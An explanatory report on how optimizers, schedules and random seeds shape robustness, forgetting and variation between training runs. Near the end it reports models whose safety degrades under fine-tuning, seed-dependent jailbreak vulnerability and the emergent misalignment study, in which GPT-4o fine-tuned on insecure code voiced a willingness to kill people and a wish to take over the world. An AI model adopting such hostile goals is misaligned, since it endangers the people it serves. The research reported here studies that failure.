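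The 2/η limit on sharpness applies only to plain gradient descent, since Adam and Muon rescale the gradient, which changes the condition. The limit can also stop mattering late in training. For example, the sharpness of a linear classifier with an exponential loss is at most R² times the loss, so it falls towards zero as the loss does.

### Irrelevant signal and robustness

Ma and colleagues propose a link between the optimizer and robustness. They trained image classifiers on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp (which, like Adam, divides by the recent size of the gradient). For each optimizer, they chose the learning rate with the best validation accuracy. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but the SGD models did better when they added random noise or small changes designed to cause errors to the images. Averaged over these tests and three runs, the SGD models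 scored 55.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the Adam models scored 45.3%. The gap was smaller on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where SGD scored 69.1% and Adam 65.6%.

Their explanation is that images contain a lot of signal that a classifier doesn't need, and the training loss barely constrains how the model uses it. When they removed more than half of the frequency components, mostly fine detail, from the training images, accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. They then added noise to one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the models about equally, while noise in some higher bands hurt the Adam and RMSProp models much more than the others.

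Their theory uses a linear model with three frequencies, the highest of which never appears in the data. Gradient descent leaves the weight on that frequency at its starting value, but sign descent changes it. Sign descent replaces each entry of the gradient, one per input number, with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Because each input number is a mixture of all three frequencies, this rounding creates a component at the missing frequency, just as it created one along (1, −2) in the two-weight example.

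For a linear model that fits its data exactly, the worst-case loss from a perturbation of Euclidean size r is ½r²‖w‖², so any unnecessary weight makes the model less robust. In the two-weight example, this loss is about 11% higher for sign descent. Ma and colleagues found a difference of about 15% in a simulation of their three-frequency model.

This account depends on how the data is represented. If the irrelevant signal had a separate input, the gradient for that input would be exactly zero, and sign descent would not change its weight either. The ranking of classifiers can also depend on the attack. In Euclidean distance, the training point is 2.24 from the decision boundary of the classifier with direction (2, 1) and 2.12 from that of the classifier with direction (1, 1), so the first is safer. If the attacker is instead limited in the total absolute change to the inputs, the second is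 safer, because reaching its boundary takes a total change of 3 rather than 2.5.

The theory is less well supported for real networks than for linear models. Ma and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how quickly each network's output can change with its input, and the SGD models had the lowest bound on every dataset. However, the bounds are loose, and on CIFAR-100 they were 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, a very small difference compared with the 10-point gap in robust accuracy. I think the experiments are good evidence that optimizers affect the robustness of image classifiers. I also think the frequency tests support the explanation better than these bounds do.

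### Language models trained for about one pass

Most of the assumptions behind the margin theorems fail when a developer pretrains a language model for about one pass over its data. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. The K2 Team's restart threshold of 0.97 suggests that its largest model's normal loss was not close to zero. When the data is not separable, the loss can have a minimum at finite weights, in which case the weights need not grow forever in one direction.

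Even if the data were separable, the run would probably be too short to get close to the solution the theorems predict. The natural logarithm of the K2 model's 450,000 steps is only about 13, so an error that shrinks as 1/log t could still be substantial. Transformers also don't generally have the scaling property that the theorem for non-linear networks requires, and AdamW's weight decay works against the unlimited growth in the weights that the theorems describe.

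The sharpness condition is a local calculation that doesn't require separable data, but it describes whether training can settle at a minimum. A one-pass run uses new text at every step and usually stops before settling. Random batches and a changing learning rate also complicate the condition.

The difference between the update rules does carry over. Unlike gradient descent, sign descent and Muon make small components of the gradient larger relative to big ones. In a run that stops early, this could affect which patterns a model learns at all, particularly rare ones. Theorists have pursued this idea for Muon by treating the model's weight matrices as associative memories. But the margin theorems don't predict whether changing the optimizer would make a language model refuse fewer requests or memorize more text. They also don't measure how simple a solution is, so they can't settle whether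 training favors simple goals that would lead a model to scheme.

Fine-tuning is closer to the conditions of the theory. A developer may train on a small dataset for many epochs and bring the loss near zero, and training starts from a pretrained model whose existing behaviour matters. In the linear case, gradient descent would fit the examples while changing the model's parameters as little as possible in Euclidean distance. Another optimizer could fit the same examples but change the model's behaviour more on inputs they don't cover. Experiments are needed to determine whether real language models follow this pattern.

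## Pretraining experiments that change only the optimizer or schedule

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce, as they already do with architectures. Early in a neural network's training, a run can still move from the neighbourhood of one minimum to that of another, so the optimizer can affect which one it reaches. An architecture can also represent more functions than training will find, and the optimizer helps determine which of them are within reach. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers still judge optimizers as if the loss surface had only one lowest point, where every optimizer that converges reaches the same solution and a better one just gets there sooner.

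They support this with small experiments, which they compare to thought experiments. In one, a network with a single hidden layer learned three versions of MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) one after another, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. They trained copies of the network from the same starting weights with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how changing one weight alters the gradients of others. They tuned each optimizer separately and used the test error to decide when to stop training on each task. After the third task, the Shampoo network had the best average accuracy over all three, which they attribute to it forgetting less of the earlier ones. In another, networks learned the digits two at a time. Accuracy on the earlier pairs fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

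A gradient estimates the effect of changing each weight as if the others stayed fixed. If several changes would each reduce the loss, SGD makes all of them at once and overshoots, and later steps have to correct for it. Pascanu and colleagues think this wasted movement spreads what the network has learned over more dimensions than it needs, so later learning is more likely to disturb it. In the scrambled-digit experiment, the Shampoo network's representations did occupy fewer dimensions. That fits their explanation but doesn't show that using fewer dimensions caused the better memory. These networks are also far smaller and simpler than a language model.

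### Muon on corrupted inputs and new tasks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with larger networks in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers and two language models, keeping the architecture, data and length of training constant and tuning the learning rate for each optimizer. They tested the classifiers on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, and the language models on text with typing errors. They left SGD out of the language-model comparison because it trains this kind of model poorly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

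| Model | Measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Perplexity on misspelled text | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 354 million parameters | Perplexity on misspelled text | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

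Muon has the best average in every row, but the order of SGD and Adam depends on the architecture. Ma and colleagues had found that image classifiers trained with SGD were more robust than those trained with Adam. The same is true of the convolutional network here, but on the transformer Adam is ahead by about five points. A forecaster who had learned the order from one architecture would have ranked SGD and Adam wrongly on the other.

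The language results are harder to interpret because models with the same training budget can have different losses, and a model that predicts clean text better will probably predict misspelled text better too. The gap in loss between Adam and Muon on misspelled text is about 0.05 at both model sizes. On clean text, Li and colleagues found that Muon's loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's in somewhat smaller models trained at roughly comparable token–parameter ratios. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but Muon's advantage on clean text could plausibly explain the whole gap on misspelled text.

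Ruan and colleagues do compare optimizers at equal loss in their theory, which covers a simple linear classifier. Its classes come in groups of n, as dog breeds do. Each input has a part of strength a that it shares with its group and a part of strength b that belongs to its class alone. Training separates the groups from each other and also separates the classes within a group. The ratio of the first separation to the second is

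- √(1 + a²n/b²) for exact Muon, and
- 1 + an/b for sign descent, the simplified form of Adam.

With a = b and 100 classes per group, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for sign descent. Sign descent therefore strengthens the distinction between dogs and cars much more than the distinctions between breeds. At equal loss, the lower ratio gives a larger average margin (the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class), so Muon's advantage in this model doesn't come from a lower loss.

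The researchers also adapted the trained networks to new tasks. For images, they froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on top. Pretraining with Muon gave the highest average accuracy in all eight combinations of network and task, though some of the differences were no larger than the spread across three seeds. For text, they fine-tuned every weight with Adam on three instruction datasets. On the Alpaca set, the smaller model reached a perplexity of 15.1 (standard deviation 0.6) when pretrained with Muon and 16.3 (standard deviation 0.8) when pretrained with Adam.

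They link this better transfer to representations that use more dimensions. In GPT-2, the effective number of dimensions averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. Pascanu and colleagues, however, attribute Shampoo's better memory to representations that use fewer dimensions. Shampoo and Muon are closely related, since Shampoo without its running averages makes the same update as exact Muon. Differences in the networks and tasks may explain the conflict, but the number of dimensions clearly doesn't predict the same behaviour in every setting.

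### The learning–forgetting frontier

Fine-tuning usually increases a model's loss on its original pretraining text, which researchers call forgetting. A higher fine-tuning learning rate tends to improve performance on the new task but increase forgetting, so a single fine-tuning run is weak evidence about the base model. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune each base model at many learning rates and plot each run's loss on the new task against its loss on pretraining text. The lower-left edge of the points is the learning–forgetting frontier, which shows the lowest loss on pretraining text that a user can get at each level of performance on the new task. If one base model's frontier lies entirely below and to the left of another's, the first model is the better starting point whatever balance the user wants.

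The experiments included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on models of 30 million to 600 million parameters. In every combination of size and data budget, the best Muon model had a lower pretraining loss than the best AdamW model. Muon also had the better frontier when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW had the better one when there was enough. The crossover is the lowest token–parameter ratio tested at which AdamW's frontier was better on average.

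| Parameters | Largest ratio tested | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (mathematics questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1,280 | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 2,560 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 640 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 160 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 40 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

On StackMathQA, the crossover falls from 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model to 10 in the largest. The usual estimate of the compute-optimal ratio is about 20, so by 600 million parameters AdamW overtakes Muon at or below that ratio on all four datasets. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the trend. As models grow at a given ratio, Muon's advantage in pretraining loss shrinks, and the extra forgetting of Muon-pretrained models increases.

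The reversal mostly persisted when the researchers tried to reduce forgetting during fine-tuning. In 60-million-parameter models, they either mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning data or penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for pretraining. Both methods could delay the crossover, in some cases from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter, but AdamW still had the better frontier at large budgets. The one exception was StackMathQA with the penalty, where Muon moved ahead again at the largest budget.

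The optimizer used for fine-tuning can matter as well. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Liu, Wang and Zhang that fine-tuning all the weights causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining. In Li and colleagues' own tests on GSM8K, AdamW-pretrained models did better when fine-tuned with AdamW at every budget, but Muon-pretrained models did about equally well with either optimizer. A mismatch therefore can't explain why Muon-pretrained models fell behind at large budgets. But someone forecasting how well an AdamW-pretrained model will hold up under fine-tuning needs to know which optimizer its customers will use.

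### Why the two Muon comparisons disagree

Li and colleagues consider Ruan's result consistent with theirs because it concerns small data budgets, but the reported numbers don't fit that explanation very well. Ruan and colleagues say they trained their language models at two to ten times the usual compute-optimal ratio, or roughly 40 to 200 tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues put the crossover on Alpaca at 40 tokens per parameter for a 300-million-parameter model. Ruan's 354-million-parameter model should therefore have been at or past the crossover, yet the Muon version still had the lower perplexity on Alpaca, 12.2 against 12.5. That comparison rests on one run per optimizer, so the difference could be noise, but model size and data budget don't obviously resolve the disagreement.

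What each project measured may explain more of the difference in their results. Ruan and colleagues report how well the fine-tuned language models learned the new task but not how much they forgot, so a model that learned slightly better and forgot much more would look like a success. Their fine-tuning was also gentler, with a maximum learning rate of 0.00005, half the lowest AdamW rate in the other project. If fine-tuning barely moves the weights, the base model's lower loss is more likely to carry over, and any fragility is less likely to show. They also pretrained their language models without weight decay and on different web text. Measuring forgetting in Ruan's models over a wider range of learning rates would help separate these explanations.

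### The margin-to-spread ratio

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues looked at logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. For each prediction, they define

margin-to-spread ratio = (correct token's logit − average of the other logits) / standard deviation of the other logits.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, and the others average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The ratio is then 4. A higher ratio should make the prediction harder to upset, and Li and colleagues prove a version of this. If independent random noise of standard deviation σ disturbs every logit, the expected share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

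ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²),

where ρ is the ratio and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong logits. In the example, noise as large as the existing spread leaves at least 84% of wrong tokens below the right one. A ratio of 8 raises this to about 96%. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and 4% of that is 2,000 tokens, any one of which could become the model's top choice. The guarantee therefore says little about whether the answer itself survives.

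They then studied a single matrix that stores associations between pairs of random vectors. After one update from zero, gradient descent's ratio divided by Muon's approaches 3π/8, or about 1.18, as the number of pairs per dimension grows. In simulation, gradient descent's ratio rose above Muon's at about five pairs per dimension. But the language models used AdamW, whose first step is close to sign descent. In simulations of sign descent, the ratio was still below Muon's at 64 pairs per dimension, the most they tried. The theorem therefore predicts a reversal for an optimizer that the language model experiments didn't use.

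In the language models, AdamW's margin-to-spread ratio did overtake Muon's as the data budget grew. Li and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of 72 checkpoints and measured how much noise each could tolerate before its loss rose by a set amount. The rank correlation between this tolerance and the margin-to-spread ratio was 0.83. But the AdamW models tolerated more noise than the Muon models in all 36 combinations of model size and data budget, including the small budgets at which Muon had the higher ratio. The ratio is therefore better for ranking models trained with the same optimizer than for comparing the two optimizers.

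The noise results are consistent with a simpler account. Muon-pretrained models are more fragile at every budget, but at small budgets their lower starting loss offsets this. As the budget grows, their loss advantage shrinks and their fragility increases, until AdamW-pretrained models perform better. This account describes the reversal but doesn't explain why Muon's solutions are more fragile.

### Training length, learning rate and sharpness

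Fragility also depends on how long pretraining lasts. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that, past a certain point, more pretraining keeps lowering the pretraining loss but produces a model that is worse after fine-tuning. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, saw the same pattern with AdamW and tried to prevent it. Their starting point is an approximation for small changes to a well-trained model:

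forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights and κ here is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. Halving the curvature should halve the forgetting caused by the same change. Nobody knows the direction in advance, so the researchers tried to make the loss flatter in general.

Their most direct method was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift, but it roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

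The largest reported benefit of SAM over AdamW was 80% less forgetting, in a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of program code. At the same loss on code, loss on pretraining text had risen by 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. This case favours SAM because its advantage grew with the amount of pretraining, and the model was trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter, about 160 times the compute-optimal ratio. The benefit was smallest when models were fine-tuned on a set of general instructions, probably because these were more like the pretraining text.

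Ordinary schedule settings had similar effects. A higher peak learning rate gave a better learning–forgetting frontier, even beyond the value that minimized pretraining loss. Shortening the final learning-rate decay also improved the frontier. Decay over the last 5% of training, the shortest period tested, gave the best frontier, although decay over the last 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss. A developer who chooses settings by pretraining loss alone would therefore get a model that forgets more than necessary.

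Watts and colleagues also tested SAM on a much larger run. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the standard recipe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version's scores on general benchmarks fell 31% less than the standard version's. When they compressed the weights to four bits each, the SAM version lost 40% less performance. Compression involves no new training data, so this suggests that the fragility comes from the base model rather than from any particular fine-tuning task.

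These findings limit what we can conclude from Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results. In their experiments, changing AdamW's learning rate hardly affected the relation between a model's losses. In Watts and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of change made models differ after fine-tuning. Both results can be true because a difference in curvature may have no visible effect until the weights change. A recipe choice can therefore seem harmless in every test of the base model and still affect how the model behaves after customers adapt it.

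### Which outcomes bear on safety

Accuracy on corrupted inputs is a safety-relevant property, but a mild one. Ruan and colleagues chose the typing errors in advance and used the same ones for every model, whereas an attacker would search for the inputs that work best against a specific model. Learning new tasks well is a capability, and it could make a model easier to adapt for harmful purposes as well as useful ones.

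Forgetting is only indirect evidence about safety. The small-model experiments measured it as average loss on ordinary web text, and the base models had no safety training to forget. A model could stop refusing dangerous requests while still predicting web text well, or lose some general knowledge and still refuse. Less forgetting isn't always safer either, because unwanted behavior from pretraining might be harder to remove from a model that resists change.

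Fragile weights could still make safety training fragile, because fine-tuning that damages many earlier abilities may well damage refusal too. To test this, researchers could pretrain models with different optimizers, give them identical safety training, fine-tune them on the same harmless data at several learning rates, and measure how often each one still refuses harmful requests. None of the comparisons above measured refusal, so they don't show whether switching from AdamW to Muon would change how often a model refuses after fine-tuning.

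### Unequal tuning and unequal loss

Any ranking of optimizers also depends on how well the researchers tuned each one. With a large enough ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, so with unlimited tuning of all its settings it should never do worse than that simpler method. It still does worse in some published comparisons, because the results depend on how the researchers searched each optimizer's settings. A different search can reverse the ranking.

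What the learning rate is tuned for also matters. Li and colleagues' main comparison uses the learning rate that gives each optimizer its lowest pretraining loss. For 60-million-parameter AdamW models, that rate fell from 0.056 at 5 tokens per parameter to 0.01 at 2,560. Lower rates themselves increase forgetting, so some of the apparent effect of longer training may come from the learning rate. The researchers partly addressed this by also fine-tuning models pretrained at the next five higher rates and using the best results from all of them. AdamW still overtook Muon, so tuning for pretraining loss probably doesn't explain the reversal by itself.

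These experiments also can't hold everything else equal. Models trained with different optimizers on the same number of tokens usually end with different losses. Stopping the faster run early can equalize the losses, but that model will have seen less data and may not have finished its learning-rate decay, both of which affect forgetting.

Watts and colleagues found that SAM led to less forgetting than AdamW even at equal pretraining loss. This is fairly strong evidence, because SAM generally needs more tokens to reach a given loss, and extra tokens tend to make forgetting worse. AdamW had a better frontier than Muon at large budgets, but that comparison used models trained on the same amount of data. At equal loss, the Muon model would have seen fewer tokens than the AdamW model, which might reduce its forgetting and narrow the gap.

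## How much repeated runs of one recipe differ

Chance differences between runs can look like the effect of a recipe choice. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry in which models trained with seed 42 seemed to improve steadily as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. When the team retrained at each size with three new seeds, the average score hardly changed with size, and each seed had a different best size.

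### Why a rerun gives a different model

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied between runs, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the results fit earlier evidence that almost any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation.

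According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing one bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left, so a small difference can grow with each update.

Hardware can cause such a disturbance even if the seed stays the same. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip. Some software also chooses between algorithms automatically, which can change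 the order.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism (getting the same result every time on one machine) from bitwise reproducibility (getting it on different hardware too). The usual "deterministic mode" in training software provides only determinism. The OPEN-1B developers designed their pretraining run so that others can recheck any step on ordinary processors. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, is deterministic from end to end. Determinism lets a developer repeat a run exactly, but it doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

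### Equal test scores, different generalization

The best-known demonstration used BERT, an early language model from Google. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier. On ordinary test sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93% of examples on average.

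McCoy and his co-authors then tested the copies on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of these sentences. Nearly all the variation was in the sixth, in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first but the first doesn't imply the second.

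Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies using grammar and those relying on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss surface, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). As in the two-weight example, several solutions fitted the training data about equally well, and here the random draw was enough to determine which one a copy learned.

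D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Runs of such a procedure can fail in different ways on new inputs, whereas every run should fail in the same way if the training data rewards a wrong rule, which is a more familiar problem.

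D'Amour and his colleagues tested for underspecification by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one pretrained checkpoint. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
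| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. Copies that did slightly better on ordinary images did not reliably do better on corrupted ones, so a developer could not identify the most robust copy from the usual test score. Ten models for detecting eye disease, which differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning, also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

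### Repeated pretraining

Repeating pretraining takes much more compute than fine-tuning 100 copies of a small model. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They wanted to separate claims about one checkpoint from claims about the procedure that produced it.

One of their tests measured gender bias. They trained a small classifier on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation, across occupations, between how the model treated male and female pronouns and the real proportion of men and women in the occupation. Accuracy was about the same for every pretraining seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range came from training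 the classifier, and a large part came from the pretraining seed.

Sellam and colleagues then trained each model further on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), but the bias of any one model was still unpredictable. The treated models ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated range, so anyone who compared a single treated model with an unrelated untreated one might have concluded that the treatment increased bias.

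They also tried pretraining from scratch on the swapped text, which appeared to reduce bias further. That improvement had a p-value of 0.005 when they allowed only for the choice of seeds, and 0.13 when they also allowed for the choice of occupations in the test. Running more seeds would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing a small set of occupations.

The main public evidence on models that generate text comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). *PolyPythias* combined 45 new pretraining runs with five existing ones to get ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same collection of documents and took 143,000 steps, but the initial weights and the contents of the batches differed.

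Pretraining was mostly stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, improved at about the same steps and represented grammatical information in similar ways. Only two of the 50 runs had an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had sudden jumps in the loss during training, and both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Two out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, so it doesn't establish whether larger models are more likely to have such runs.

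The runs agreed much less on individual answers than on averages. Van der Wal and his co-authors measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. κ between runs settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, this would mean two runs choose the same option about 62% of the time. Measures of gender bias also varied widely, though the researchers attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models.

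In the two outlying runs, statistics of the weights began to look abnormal well before scores dropped. But reliably predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and stopping a bad run that late would save little of the training cost.

### Failure rates and recipe cards

Choi and colleagues counted failed runs because an average can hide a cluster of them. They fine-tuned nine language models to detect hallucinations, meaning made-up answers to questions, with training sets of four sizes. They ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. A run failed if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on made-up ones, was below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

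One recipe trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on 2,000 examples. Its mean score was 88.4%, above the required 70%. Most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores close to guessing. A customer who paid for one run would have about a one-in-five chance of getting a bad detector. Such a detector might flag nothing, which would look the same as if the answers contained no hallucinations. Of the 27 recipes with a mean above 70%, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs.

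Recipes that worked on one dataset often failed on a related one. Choi and colleagues applied the optimizer settings from the recipes with 500 training examples to made-up statements in dialogues and in summaries.

| Model | Failed on questions (59 runs) | Failed on dialogues (29 runs) | Failed on summaries (29 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0% | 69% | 17% |
| BERT-large | 19% | 97% | 52% |
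| RoBERTa-base | 78% | 72% | 97% |
| RoBERTa-large | 22% | 97% | 90% |

Training Mistral-7B for longer, with a lower learning rate and larger LoRA matrices, cut its failure rate from 21% to 2%. The main experiments used short training without the usual gradual rise in learning rate at the start, so their failure rates may be higher than a careful engineer would get. Each run also drew its own examples from a larger pool, so the seed affected which examples the model saw as well as their order.

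Publishers rarely give users the information to judge this risk. Choi and colleagues checked the model cards (documentation) for 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, made up of the 100 most downloaded and a random 200 from the rest of the top 5,000. Four models had no card. None of the other 296 cards listed how often training fails, and only three included results from more than one run. In the random group, 56% listed the seed, which was usually the software's default of 42. Choi and colleagues propose adding a recipe card that lists the required score, the number of runs (including discarded ones), the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate.

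### The cost of showing that failures are rare

If a recipe fails with probability p and its runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any failure rate above ε, a clean record is less likely than (1 − ε)ⁿ. A clean record therefore excludes rates above ε with 95% confidence if

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or equivalently n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

For small ε, the required number is about 3/ε.

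| Failure rate to exclude | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 |
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are minimums. If one run fails, ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 93 runs instead of 59. A good recipe can easily miss the target by bad luck, since one that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure.

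Repeated fine-tuning runs often take little computing time. Choi and colleagues needed less than seven minutes of computing for 59 runs of BERT-base, and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B, which has nearly 15 billion parameters. Developers of frontier models normally do each pretraining run only once, and one successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model 59 times would mean processing about 890 trillion tokens.

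A developer can still test the one resulting checkpoint thoroughly, and those tests matter more than the recipe's failure rate when deciding whether to release it. The developer can also repeat the cheaper post-training stages from the same base model, but this measures only the variation that post-training adds. It doesn't show how a second base model would have behaved, which someone forecasting the next pretraining run needs to know.

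### Whether scale and averaging remove the problem

For averages on ordinary inputs, this generally matters less in frontier models, because large models and broad averages vary less between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Even in these models, the effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so one run could have given the wrong sign. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports greater variation across eight seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity on Wikipedia and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, were relatively stable, but accuracy on other benchmarks varied widely.

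Some of the variation in ordinary test scores comes from luck with the particular questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.80 points in test error across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions is only 0.21 points. For BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation reflected real differences between runs. The failure rates in the table above don't show a consistent benefit of size either. On questions, BERT-large failed more often than BERT-base, while RoBERTa-large failed less often than RoBERTa-base.

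The evidence for an effect of model size is better in pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After an earlier period of divergence, larger models became more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. Predictions converged more reliably for common words and grammatical words than for rare words and content words. The weaker convergence on rare words is important for safety because private names and dangerous technical terms are often rare.

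Larger models are also more likely to acquire a given ability, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which describes abilities that appear suddenly during training in some runs and not in others. Larger models should therefore vary less between runs on tasks that small models sometimes fail. Their performance on tasks at the edge of their own abilities could still depend on the seed.

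Direct evidence on safety behaviour is limited and comes mostly from fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, harmfulness rose substantially under every seed, but the size of the rise was less predictable. One recipe for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Emergent misalignment can also depend on the seed, and Chang and colleagues found that identically trained models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

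The largest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and his co-authors mention is ten 7-billion-parameter models by Madaan and colleagues, who have not released the checkpoints. Even if all ten models were sound, that would rule out only failure rates above 26%. The claim that frontier models hardly vary between seeds is still an extrapolation for refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and behaviour on unusual inputs.

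## Fine-tuning settings and safety behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 ordinary programming requests paired with code that contained hidden security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that it expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, neither of which appeared in the training examples. Copies fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, and the behaviour would have been hard to predict by reading the training data.

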